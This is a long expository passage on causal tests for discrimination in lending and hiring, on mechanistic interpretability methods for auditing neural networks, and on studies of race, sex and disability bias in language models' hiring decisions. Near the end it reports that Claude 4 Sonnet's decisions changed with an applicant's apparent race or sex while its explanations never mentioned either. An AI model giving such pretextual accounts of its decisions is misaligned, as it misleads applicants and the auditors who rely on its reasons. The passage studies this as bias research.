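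Allowing an input can also make a fair system count as unfair. Chockler and Halpern describe a system that approves all men because their salaries are high and all women because their impulsivity is low. Once the regulator allows salary, the test changes a woman's impulsivity to a man's high level but leaves her salary low, and the system refuses her.

### Direct effects are not the same as disparate treatment

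In the simplest cases, disparate treatment corresponds to a direct effect and disparate impact to an indirect one. An open deduction for race is disparate treatment, and a minimum income that excludes more of one group is a matter for disparate impact. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) uses nearly the same correspondence. It models direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining attributes" such as postcode.

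It fails when someone chooses a proxy deliberately. If the lender drops its one-point deduction and puts more weight on postcodes because a manager wants fewer borrowers from group 1, the direct effect is zero, but American law treats this as intentional discrimination. In a more devious example from Chockler and Halpern, a bank gets permission to use salaries and to convert them into internal units. While converting them, it replaces the last digit with a 0 or a 1 according to the applicant's sex, so that 87,325 becomes either 87,320 or 87,321. The model can now base its decision entirely on sex, and the whole effect passes through an input that the regulator has allowed. To catch this, the regulator has to know how the bank computes each input from the original data.

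The translation also fails when the attribute correlates with the outcome without causing it. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine that richer job candidates tend to be more conservative and to have attended more reputable universities. A model that rewards those universities will select conservatives more often. Changing a candidate's politics would not change the model's decision, so the direct and indirect effects of political belief are both zero, and Binkyte and colleagues conclude that the gap should not count as discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable for disparate treatment, but a disparate impact claim requires showing that the employer's *practice* caused the gap, not that the attribute did. Where the law protects political belief, as in Northern Ireland, an employer might well have to justify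 its preference for those universities.

The two problems can also occur together. The religion of an applicant's parents predicts her own religion well but is not an effect of it. If a lender used the parents' religion to exclude people of one faith, an auditor who changed only the applicant's own religion would find no effect of any kind.

Finally, whether an effect is direct depends on how much detail the graph contains. If the auditor leaves income out of the lender's graph, the direct effect grows from 1 point to 9, because the points that ran through income now count as direct. Adding detail can turn a direct effect into an indirect one. If the lender used a neural network that inferred the applicant's group and then lowered her score, an auditor who treated the inference as a mediator would classify the effect as indirect. The lender's conduct would be the same however the expert drew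 the graph, so the court's verdict should be the same too.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The lender's equations are known exactly, but an auditor who has only records of past applicants has to estimate the effects using assumptions that the records cannot fully confirm.

The auditor has to assume that there are no hidden common causes. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with invented data about an employer in a state that bans discrimination based on past convictions. In their data, 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, compared with 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without one. Overall, it hires 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one, so it does not appear to penalize convictions. But the employer prefers men, and nearly everyone with a conviction is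 a man. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. An auditor whose data did not include sex could not discover this.

Even if nothing influences the protected attribute, a hidden variable may influence both a mediator and the outcome. Family wealth, for example, might affect both where people live and whether they repay their loans. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a model that seems causally fair can turn out to be unfair in use if the analyst has overlooked such causes. He develops tools that estimate how unfair the model could be for a given strength of hidden influence, so an auditor could report a range instead of a single figure.

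The graph also has to be correct. Suppose that living in a risky postcode itself lowers people's incomes because there are fewer jobs nearby:

income = 50 − A − 3 × (postcode risk − 2)

The average incomes are still 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1, and the average scores are still 36 and 21. But now only 0.8 of the 15-point gap runs from group to income to score without involving the postcode. Another 7.2 points run from group to postcode to income to score, 6 run through postcode alone, and 1 is direct. The postcode is now involved in 13.2 points instead of 6. Both graphs fit the group averages equally well, so to tell which is right, the auditor would need data on how income varies with postcode within each group, or outside knowledge about local jobs.

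The choice of rule also affects the result for this graph, because the 7.2 points pass through a proxy and then through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues' definitions count them towards proxy discrimination but not towards unresolved discrimination. Binkyte and colleagues regard a path as justified if at least one variable on it explains the disparity, which would excuse all 7.2 points. They also acknowledge that experts can disagree about the right graph, that different algorithms find different graphs in the same data, and that small differences between graphs can produce quite different estimates of discrimination.

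The natural effects require a further assumption because they involve combinations that nobody can observe. Y(1, M(0)) is the score of someone in group 1 who has the income and postcode she would have had in group 0. Pearl explains that even a randomized experiment with two groups cannot reveal this score, because the same person would have to go through both conditions. Analysts usually assume that, after accounting for the measured background variables, the value a mediator would take in one group is independent of the outcome that each value would produce in the other group. If that assumption is false, two causal models can fit every possible experiment and still imply direct effects of different sizes.

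An auditor with access to the scoring software can avoid part of this problem. She can apply Pearl's version of the *Carson* test by entering the applicant's actual income and postcode, changing the group and reading the new score. But she cannot observe the income the applicant would have had in the other group, which she needs to measure the pathway through income.

Nabi and Shpitser think that when the data cannot determine an effect, analysts should say so rather than improvise a correction. In predicting reoffending, for example, they would rather fail today and find a better method later than adopt an improper fix that preserves discrimination.

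### Removing a pathway

Deleting an input does not always remove an objectionable pathway. Kilbertus and colleagues show that leaving out a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any of the model's other inputs. That is true of the lender's original equations, but not if postcodes lower incomes. In that case each point of postcode risk reduces income by 3 and therefore the score by 2.4, even if the model never receives the postcode. To cancel this influence, the lender has to keep the postcode as an input and add 2.4 points for each point of risk. Similarly, a model generally has to receive the protected attribute to remove that attribute's unresolved influence on an input while keeping the influence that a resolving variable justifies.

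Another repair also uses the protected attribute, but only to stop the model from reproducing a direct effect through a proxy. Suppose the lender trains a model on scores that past loan officers gave using the original formula, including the one-point deduction. In real data, the groups overlap. Let the two groups be of equal size, with 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 living in postcodes with a risk of 5 and everyone else in postcodes with a risk of 2. Assume income gives no further information about a person's group.

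If the lender trains the model without A, the deduction does not vanish. People in the riskier postcodes lost 0.8 points on average because of their group, and people in the safer ones lost 0.2. The model attributes the difference to the postcode, so living in a riskier area now costs 6.6 points instead of 6. The repair has three steps:

1. Fit the model with income, postcode risk and A. It learns the weights 0.8, −2 and −1, which keeps the deduction separate from the postcode.
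2. Score each new applicant twice with her own income and postcode, once as a member of group 0 and once as a member of group 1. The refused applicant gets 22 and 21.
3. Average the two scores, using each group's share of the whole population as its weight. She gets 21.5, and an applicant with an income of 50 and a postcode risk of 2 gets 35.5.

The weights have to be the same for everyone. If the lender weighted the two scores by the probability that a person with this postcode belongs to each group, it would reproduce the model that never received A.

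The gap falls from 15 points to 14, and the applicant still does not get a loan. The repair removes the direct effect and prevents it from reappearing in the weight on the postcode, but leaves the existing effects of income and postcode unchanged. Nabi and Shpitser's own method can target any path whose effect can be identified from the data. It looks for a "fair world", a probability distribution as close as possible to the real one in which the effect along the forbidden paths is zero or within a chosen limit, and makes predictions from that distribution.

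### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Lenders often remove inputs that they identify as proxies, and their predictions get worse. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a compromise in November 2026. The first part of his framework is a test of proxy capacity, meaning how well an input reveals membership of a protected group. The test divides the input's values into regions and looks for the one where the group makes up the largest share of people. The input fails if this share reaches a threshold

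T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, T is about 0.83. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be much harder to reach for small groups. It would require B to be about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of people, but only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

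The test looks for the most revealing region rather than an average, so it can catch proxies that mutual information obscures. In the 1994 census data that Weerts and colleagues used, it flags "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. However, the result depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. In the overlapping groups above, 80% of people in the riskier postcodes belong to group 1, so postcode passes at B = 19, where the threshold is 95%, but fails at B = 3, where it is 75%.

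The second part of the framework adds a correction to each person's value of the flagged input, which a separate model calculates from the person's other inputs. Sharma trains this model to reduce the largest share in the test while keeping the corrections small. It uses group membership data during training but not when scoring new applicants.

On synthetic data, the adjustment reduced proxy capacity by 35% to 72%, and every input that had failed the test then passed. Where the flagged input was a strong predictor, adjusting it kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that the lender would have lost by deleting it. Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. At B = 3, low education only just revealed membership of the census category "some other race alone". Deleting education lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.896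 to 0.887. Adjusting education instead preserved 51% to 89% of that difference at three settings of one version of the adjuster.

Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. He does not claim that an adjusted input complies with the law, and he notes that several inputs that each pass the test can together reveal a person's group.

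The framework also does not measure a causal pathway. The adjusted postcode risk is the original risk plus a correction that depends only on other inputs, so if an auditor raises the original risk from 2 to 5 and holds those inputs fixed, the adjusted risk also rises by 3. The adjustment makes it harder to guess an applicant's group from the postcode risk alone, but unless the retrained model gives that risk less weight, her postcode will lower her score by as many points as before.

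## Tracing causal pathways inside a neural network

Anyone who reads the lender's scoring formula can see how much it deducts for a postcode. A neural network that scores résumés may contain billions of weights, and none of them has a label such as "sex" or "career gap". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Many of the field's methods are forms of mediation analysis in which the mediator is part of the model.

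### A part of the model as the mediator

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of neurons, each of which outputs a single number. An analyst can choose any of these components as the mediator M. Let x be the accountant's résumé and x′ the same résumé with a coeducational college in place of the women's college. M(x) stands for the component's activations when the model reads x. Y(x, m) is the score when the model reads x but the analyst sets those activations to m. The indirect effect through the component is

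IE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

In the accountant's case, overwriting the activations that encoded her sex raised her score from 57 to 61, so the indirect effect is 4 points out of a total effect of 5. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines the indirect effect this way and averages it over many inputs to make a general claim. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so anyone comparing published figures should check the sign.

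This is the natural indirect effect, with a component in place of income or postcode. Nobody can observe it in a person, but an analyst can compute it by running the model again. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers have complete control over a network's computation and can read every value and connection in it. Hidden common causes inside the model are therefore not a concern. Researchers can also rerun the same résumé thousands of times if they have the weights and fix any randomness in how the model picks its output. The hard part is choosing which components to change and what values to give them.

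### Probing

Probing tests what information a component contains. The analyst runs the model on a few thousand résumés from people whose sex she knows, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict sex from them, without changing the model itself. She then compares the classifier's accuracy on résumés it has not seen with that of a classifier trained on scrambled labels. If the real classifier does much better, the layer contains information about sex.

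A probe can show that a model encodes information such as an applicant's sex without showing that the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues warn that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating its effect on the output. In Tschantz's terms, a probe detects the capacity to act as a proxy, rather than use as a proxy. A language model given a résumé containing "she" will probably encode the applicant's sex whether or not this affects its output, so a successful probe is weak evidence of discrimination.

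### Activation patching

To test use, the analyst has to intervene. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard procedure with an example about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
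4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

A component that changes the output when patched is handling some difference between the two prompts. The method cannot show how the model handles anything the prompts share. Both prompts here are in English, so this pair would not reveal where the model represents the language, though a pair in English and Italian might. Patching between a résumé that lists a women's college and one that lists a coeducational college will find components that respond to sex, but also components that respond to any other difference between the colleges. Auditors who use patching therefore face the same dispute about what to hold fixed.

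Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a component's effect on a continuous scale, usually as the difference between the raw scores the model gives two possible answers. A yes-or-no measure can make an important component look irrelevant because the component did not push the output over a threshold by itself. An auditor can use the score difference to find components, then report how each one affected the decision, since but-for causation depends on the decision.

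Ordinary patching can affect everything downstream of the patched component. In path patching, the analyst passes the new value to only one later component and leaves the rest of the model as it was. This can show whether the model's inference about sex affects the score directly or through something else, such as an estimate of the applicant's commitment to work.

### Interchange interventions on a learned subspace

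A concept often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, so replacing one neuron may change only a fraction of it. An interchange intervention on a subspace replaces the pattern instead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the formula as

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A(h) + D A(h′)]

where h is the list of activations from the applicant's run and h′ the list from the comparison run. A converts activations into new coordinates, D selects the coordinates that encode the concept, and I is the identity matrix, so that I − D selects all the others. A⁻¹ converts the result back.

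Suppose a layer has two neurons, and A turns their values into a sum and a difference. The sum encodes sex, and the difference encodes something else. The accountant's neurons have values of 3 and 1, so her coordinates are 4 and 2. A matched man's neurons have values of 1 and 0, so his coordinates are 1 and 1. The analyst replaces her sum with his and keeps her difference, so her coordinates become 1 and 2. These convert back to neuron values of 1.5 and −0.5, and the model finishes the calculation from there.

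The analyst has to learn A. In a method called distributed alignment search, she starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model deducts four points if it infers that the applicant is a woman. The hypothesis predicts the score after every swap. A training procedure adjusts A until the model's scores match the predictions, without changing the model's weights. She then checks how often the predictions hold for new pairs of résumés.

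A high success rate supports the claim that the subspace carries the hypothesized variable, but the search may have found the pattern only because it was designed to find one. Grant and colleagues, who use only linear transformations, cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear transformation could align any hypothesis with a network. Mueller and colleagues observe that a low success rate does not show what was wrong with the hypothesis.

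### Steering and ablation

In steering, the analyst adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, such as the average difference between those for women's and men's résumés, and observes how the output changes. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers have found directions for concepts as specific as typically female names and the Golden Gate Bridge. If adding the "woman" direction lowers scores across many résumés, the direction can affect scores. This does not show that it affected the accountant's score, because her activations may have moved very little along it. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15, and an effect at that strength is weak evidence of how the model scores ordinary applicants.

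In ablation, the analyst instead removes information by setting a component to zero or to its average value, or by erasing a direction, and then measures what the model can no longer do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper, notes the objection that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really have. In Mueller's example, the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their average is the center, a pair of values that never occurs.

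Ablation also fits discrimination law poorly because it does not supply a comparator. Suppose the model deducts two points for women and adds two for men. Erasing the information about sex would raise the accountant's score from 57 to 59, the score of an applicant of no discernible sex. Patching in the value from a man's résumé would raise it to 61. The cutoff is 60, so only patching shows that a man would have got the interview.

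### Two units and one rejection

The result of a patching test can depend on which applicant's activations are copied into the other's run. Suppose that a model rejects an applicant if either of two units is 1. Unit A is 1 if the model infers that the applicant is a woman, and unit B is 1 if it detects a long career gap. Both units are 1 for Maria and 0 for David.

| Run | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
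|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, unchanged | 1 | 1 | Reject |
| David, unchanged | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| David, A switched on | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| Maria, A switched off | 0 | 1 | Reject |
| Maria, B switched off | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| Maria, both switched off | 0 | 0 | Accept |

Copying Maria's value of A into David's run changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of patch denoising and say that it tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the behavior. Copying David's value of A into Maria's run changes nothing. They call this kind of patch noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior.

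But-for causation is about necessity, so the matching test is to switch A off in Maria's own run. She would still have been rejected, so her inferred sex is not a but-for cause. The employer's expert could truthfully report this, and Maria's expert could truthfully report that inferring "woman" is enough to get an applicant rejected. Her case is overdetermined, like that of the warehouse applicant who was too old and had no license. The last two rows of the table show this. With B off, Maria's outcome depends entirely on A, which makes A a cause under Wright's test and under Chockler and Halpern's.

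If the model instead rejected people only when both units were on, the results would reverse. Switching A on in David's run would not change his outcome, but switching it off in Maria's would prevent her rejection. Her sex would be a but-for cause that the sufficiency test had missed.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, noising cannot find all the causes when any one is enough to produce the effect, and denoising cannot find them all when every one is needed. Most existing search methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant causes. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, since the effects of several components usually add up. Chen and colleagues then examined GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and found groups of connections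 in which removing one had little effect. The connections in each group nearly always came from components with the same function.

An auditor cannot test every combination of components, since even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Chen and colleagues suggest running both the noising and denoising tests on every connection. If only denoising detects a connection, the model probably has a substitute for it. If only noising detects it, the connection probably works jointly with others. If both detect it, its effect probably adds to the effects of other connections.

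Some models also have backup components that become active only when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose one attention head causes the accountant's four-point deduction. If the analyst disables it and a backup restores 2.8 points of the deduction, her score rises only to 58.2, and the head does not look like a but-for cause. But if the backup also responds to her sex, neither component would have lowered a man's score, and he would have scored 61. The right comparison removes every route by which her sex could lower the score.

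The opposite mistake is to trace each link in a causal chain and assume that the first event must affect the final outcome. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not. Similarly, an inference about sex might change a later unit that affects the score, while another effect of the same inference cancels the first. The auditor therefore has to measure the inference's overall effect on the score.

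### Unnatural states and disputed units

In the example with two neurons, the intervention produced a value of −0.5. If neurons in that layer are never negative on real résumés, the intervention put the model in a state that no applicant could have caused. Grant and colleagues prove that such states are almost unavoidable if an analyst swaps individual neurons often enough. For example, if the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius r centered at (0, 0), the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods, including interchange interventions on a learned subspace, and found that all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

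The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that never operates on real inputs, because the score may then change for a reason unrelated to how the model treats applicants. The harmful cases that Grant and colleagues construct are synthetic, so it is not clear how often this would spoil a real audit. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation is from the component's usual range. It flags the result if the distance exceeds a threshold and the patch accounts for at least 10% of the original difference in output. If an expert reports that a man would have scored 61, the patch behind that figure should be able to pass a check like this.

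Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to treat as units, and Mueller and colleagues review the candidates. A whole layer contains too much information for a precise explanation. Single neurons are easy to list, but many respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalized words and the names of animals. Directions across many neurons are often easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many of them. Some concepts may not be directions at all. For example, models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. A model may not have a single unit for race, just as race may not be a single thing in society.

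### Whether two analysts reach the same answer

Much of the research on reliability concerns circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform some task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only options from published software. A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing whether the behavior came from early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

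The grid contained 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of combinations) attributed the behavior to many components in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

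Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers were responsible, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Randomly drawn circuits would have disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the methods do find something real. But the circuits were hardly more likely than chance to get the same sentences right, so the analysts were not simply describing one mechanism in different ways.

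The study covers one task and one small, old model, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. It also concerns where a behavior is located, while a discrimination claim depends on whether an attribute changed the decision. Two experts could disagree about which layers process an applicant's sex and still agree that changing it adds four points to the score. Even so, a company that files a single circuit as the explanation of its hiring model would be reporting one of many results it could have obtained.

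Méloux and colleagues, who first posted their study in October 2025, looked for the source of the instability. They first computed exact indirect effects in GPT-2 small. The effect of a given connection varied considerably across inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the average. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They then repeatedly resampled the data, searched for a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appeared in either. Across three models and three language tasks, the average overlap was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799, but in one model a change of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one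 was only 0.086.

These results are less worrying for an individual complaint than for claims about the whole system. For one input and one specified comparison, the indirect effect is an exact number, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. The variation arises when someone generalizes from a sample of inputs to the whole system. The accountant's expert can therefore measure exactly how a particular patch changed the accountant's score. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats women in general has to estimate from a sample, and so does an expert who uses a circuit identified using other people's résumés to explain how the model scored hers.

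Even an exact number supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten well-known interpretability papers to see whether they stated these assumptions. For activation patching, they include that the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant ones, and that the measure captures the behavior in question. None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a test such as faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior) as if it established causation, and another three did so in part.

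Unstated assumptions have sometimes turned out to be false. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which patching the apparently correct direction changed the model's behavior as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. In an audit for sex discrimination, the first result alone might have convinced a court that the direction representing sex caused the model's decision.

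The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and only one person coded it. A follow-up with two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, which are unlikely to mention one. The ten papers are therefore the better evidence. They show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but they can't show how common it is.

### Guidelines, error bars and narrower claims

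*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes shared review guidelines. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Their early suggestions include running every method on a random model to check that it finds nothing, and following every probe with an intervention. They do not want anyone to treat a completed checklist as proof. The paper does not supply the system it proposes, so an expert today has no agreed standard to point to.

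Preregistration would help even before a standard exists. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Mahale also proposes that analysts filing evidence list every defensible combination of settings, run them all, and report the share that supports the most common conclusion. In the accountant's case, the conclusion might be that a man would have scored at least 60. If 46 of 50 analyses agreed, the share would be 92%, enough for a regulator who required 90% but not for one who required 95%. Neither side's expert could then pick the one analysis that suited the client, although they could still argue about which settings belonged on the list.

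For claims about a whole circuit, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is well above the average they found.

An auditor can also make a narrower claim. An expert can report that overwriting one direction raised the accountant's score from 57 to 61 without knowing the rest of the circuit, and another expert with the same model and the same two résumés can check the number. They may still dispute whether the direction encodes sex or something else, such as the prestige of her college. The auditor can test this on résumés that reveal sex in other ways, such as through a pronoun, and can patch unrelated directions to confirm that they don't have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends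 similar controls. It also treats evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores a behavior, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Maria's case would fail the ablation test because either unit alone was enough to reject her.

Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one. If the accountant's score stays at 57 after the auditor overwrites the direction, her sex may not have mattered, or the model may also encode it elsewhere. Editing the résumé is a partial check. If the version with a man's details scores 62 and no direction the auditor has tried explains the difference, the model is responding to something in the edit that the auditor has not yet found.

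## Experiments on hiring, lending and admissions decisions by language models

Since 2025, researchers have run tests of this kind on language models that decide whom to interview, admit or lend to. Most are correspondence studies with a model in place of the employer or lender. Researchers who also want to intervene on the activations need an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights.

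### Gaps that appear when the prompt becomes realistic

Earlier experiments had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and sex gaps from its hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer would write. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés for IT jobs and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. With short, simple prompts, the gaps were about 2 percentage points or less.

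Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The race gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and the gaps always favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity on Meta's page, which Karvonen and Marks suspected were responsible, left the gaps much the same.

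The race gap disappeared when the three proprietary models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor whose prompt differs slightly from the employer's could therefore miss a gap that real applicants face.

In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white applicants and men. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex on 63 résumés, but none of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or sex. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. It noted that both had mostly military and government experience, but called her skills transferable and counted his background against him. If a human manager had given those two explanations, a plaintiff could have used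 them as evidence of pretext.

For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks also tried removing race and sex from the activations. They found a direction for each attribute using a separate set of invented decision prompts, then applied this formula at every layer and every word:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race or sex, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The formula sets every applicant's position along u to b and leaves the rest of v unchanged. After this change, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

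Karvonen and Marks also tested the same directions on résumés where only a college suggested the applicant's race. The résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favored applicants from the first pair, and the directions removed most of the gap. Colleges differ in many ways besides race, but the directions came from names in a different dataset, so this result is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

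The intervention also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points and changed overall acceptance rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favored group would add roughly half the race gap plus half the sex gap, or about 12 points if both gaps were as large as the study's maximum. A rejection that becomes an acceptance under this intervention therefore does not prove that the applicant's race or sex caused the rejection.

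### What alignment training changed

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pre-training) and then to follow instructions and respect human norms (alignment training). Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models before and after alignment training. They generated candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment, and wrote eight versions of each résumé, each explicitly stating a different combination of sex, race (Black or white) and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, and a regression separated the weight of each attribute from the weight of education, experience, grades and skills.

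| Comparison | Pre-trained models | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black with white candidates | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled with non-disabled candidates | −3% | −6% | −41% |

The figures for models are changes in the odds of selection. A 13% advantage means that an aligned model would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time, roughly the same effect as an extra year of education. All 20 aligned models favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. The effect of disability varied by model but was negative on average.

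The human figures come from a review of 169 correspondence experiments. The comparison is rough because those experiments measured employers' positive responses to applications, not choices between two candidates. Still, differences in method alone seem unlikely to explain why Black applicants faced a 32% penalty in the human experiments but had an advantage with the language models.

To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their pre-trained versions. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These increases are from a low baseline, because the pre-trained models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Alignment also increased the weight on each qualification, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, sex and race therefore came to matter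 somewhat more and disability less, although disabled candidates still face a larger absolute penalty from aligned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates fared worst because the alignment data contained less about them. They examined the safety data for Olmo-3, a model family with public training data. Examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. In the final layer of Olmo-3 32B, alignment shifted the influence of being female or Black towards selection and the influence of disability slightly away from it. The two patterns are consistent with each other, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether retraining a model on more balanced data would shrink the penalty.

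### A search for race inside two small models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Their prompts briefly described a university or job applicant, with details such as a name, a grade average, and the number of clubs and recommendation letters. Gemma admitted 26% more applicants with white names than with Black names. LLaMA hired 60% more applicants with Asian names than with white names. When one prompt asked the models not to discriminate, Gemma's bias in hiring more than doubled, and LLaMA accepted almost everyone.

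The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that encoded race. They swapped in the subspace's values from another applicant, and counted the swap as successful if it had the same effect on the model's decision as changing the applicant's name. In Gemma, swaps at the best location succeeded 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring. In LLaMA, the best result was 72%. Gemma's subspace took up 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well have encoded more than race.

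Next, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average across races. To measure bias, they took the standard deviation of the decisions across four races for the same qualifications, averaged it over all profiles and multiplied by 100, which gives a score from 0 to 50. In Gemma, replacing the values reduced this score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. In LLaMA, it reduced the score for admissions but not for hiring. Deleting the subspace reduced Gemma's admissions score further, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Rejecting everyone gives a score of zero, so the score has to be read alongside the acceptance rates.

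Averaging also overcorrected. Before it, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 49.75% of those with Black names, a ratio just above the four-fifths threshold. Afterwards, it admitted 57.5% and 62.75% respectively, so a gap of about 12 points in favor of white names became a gap of about 5 points in favor of Black names.

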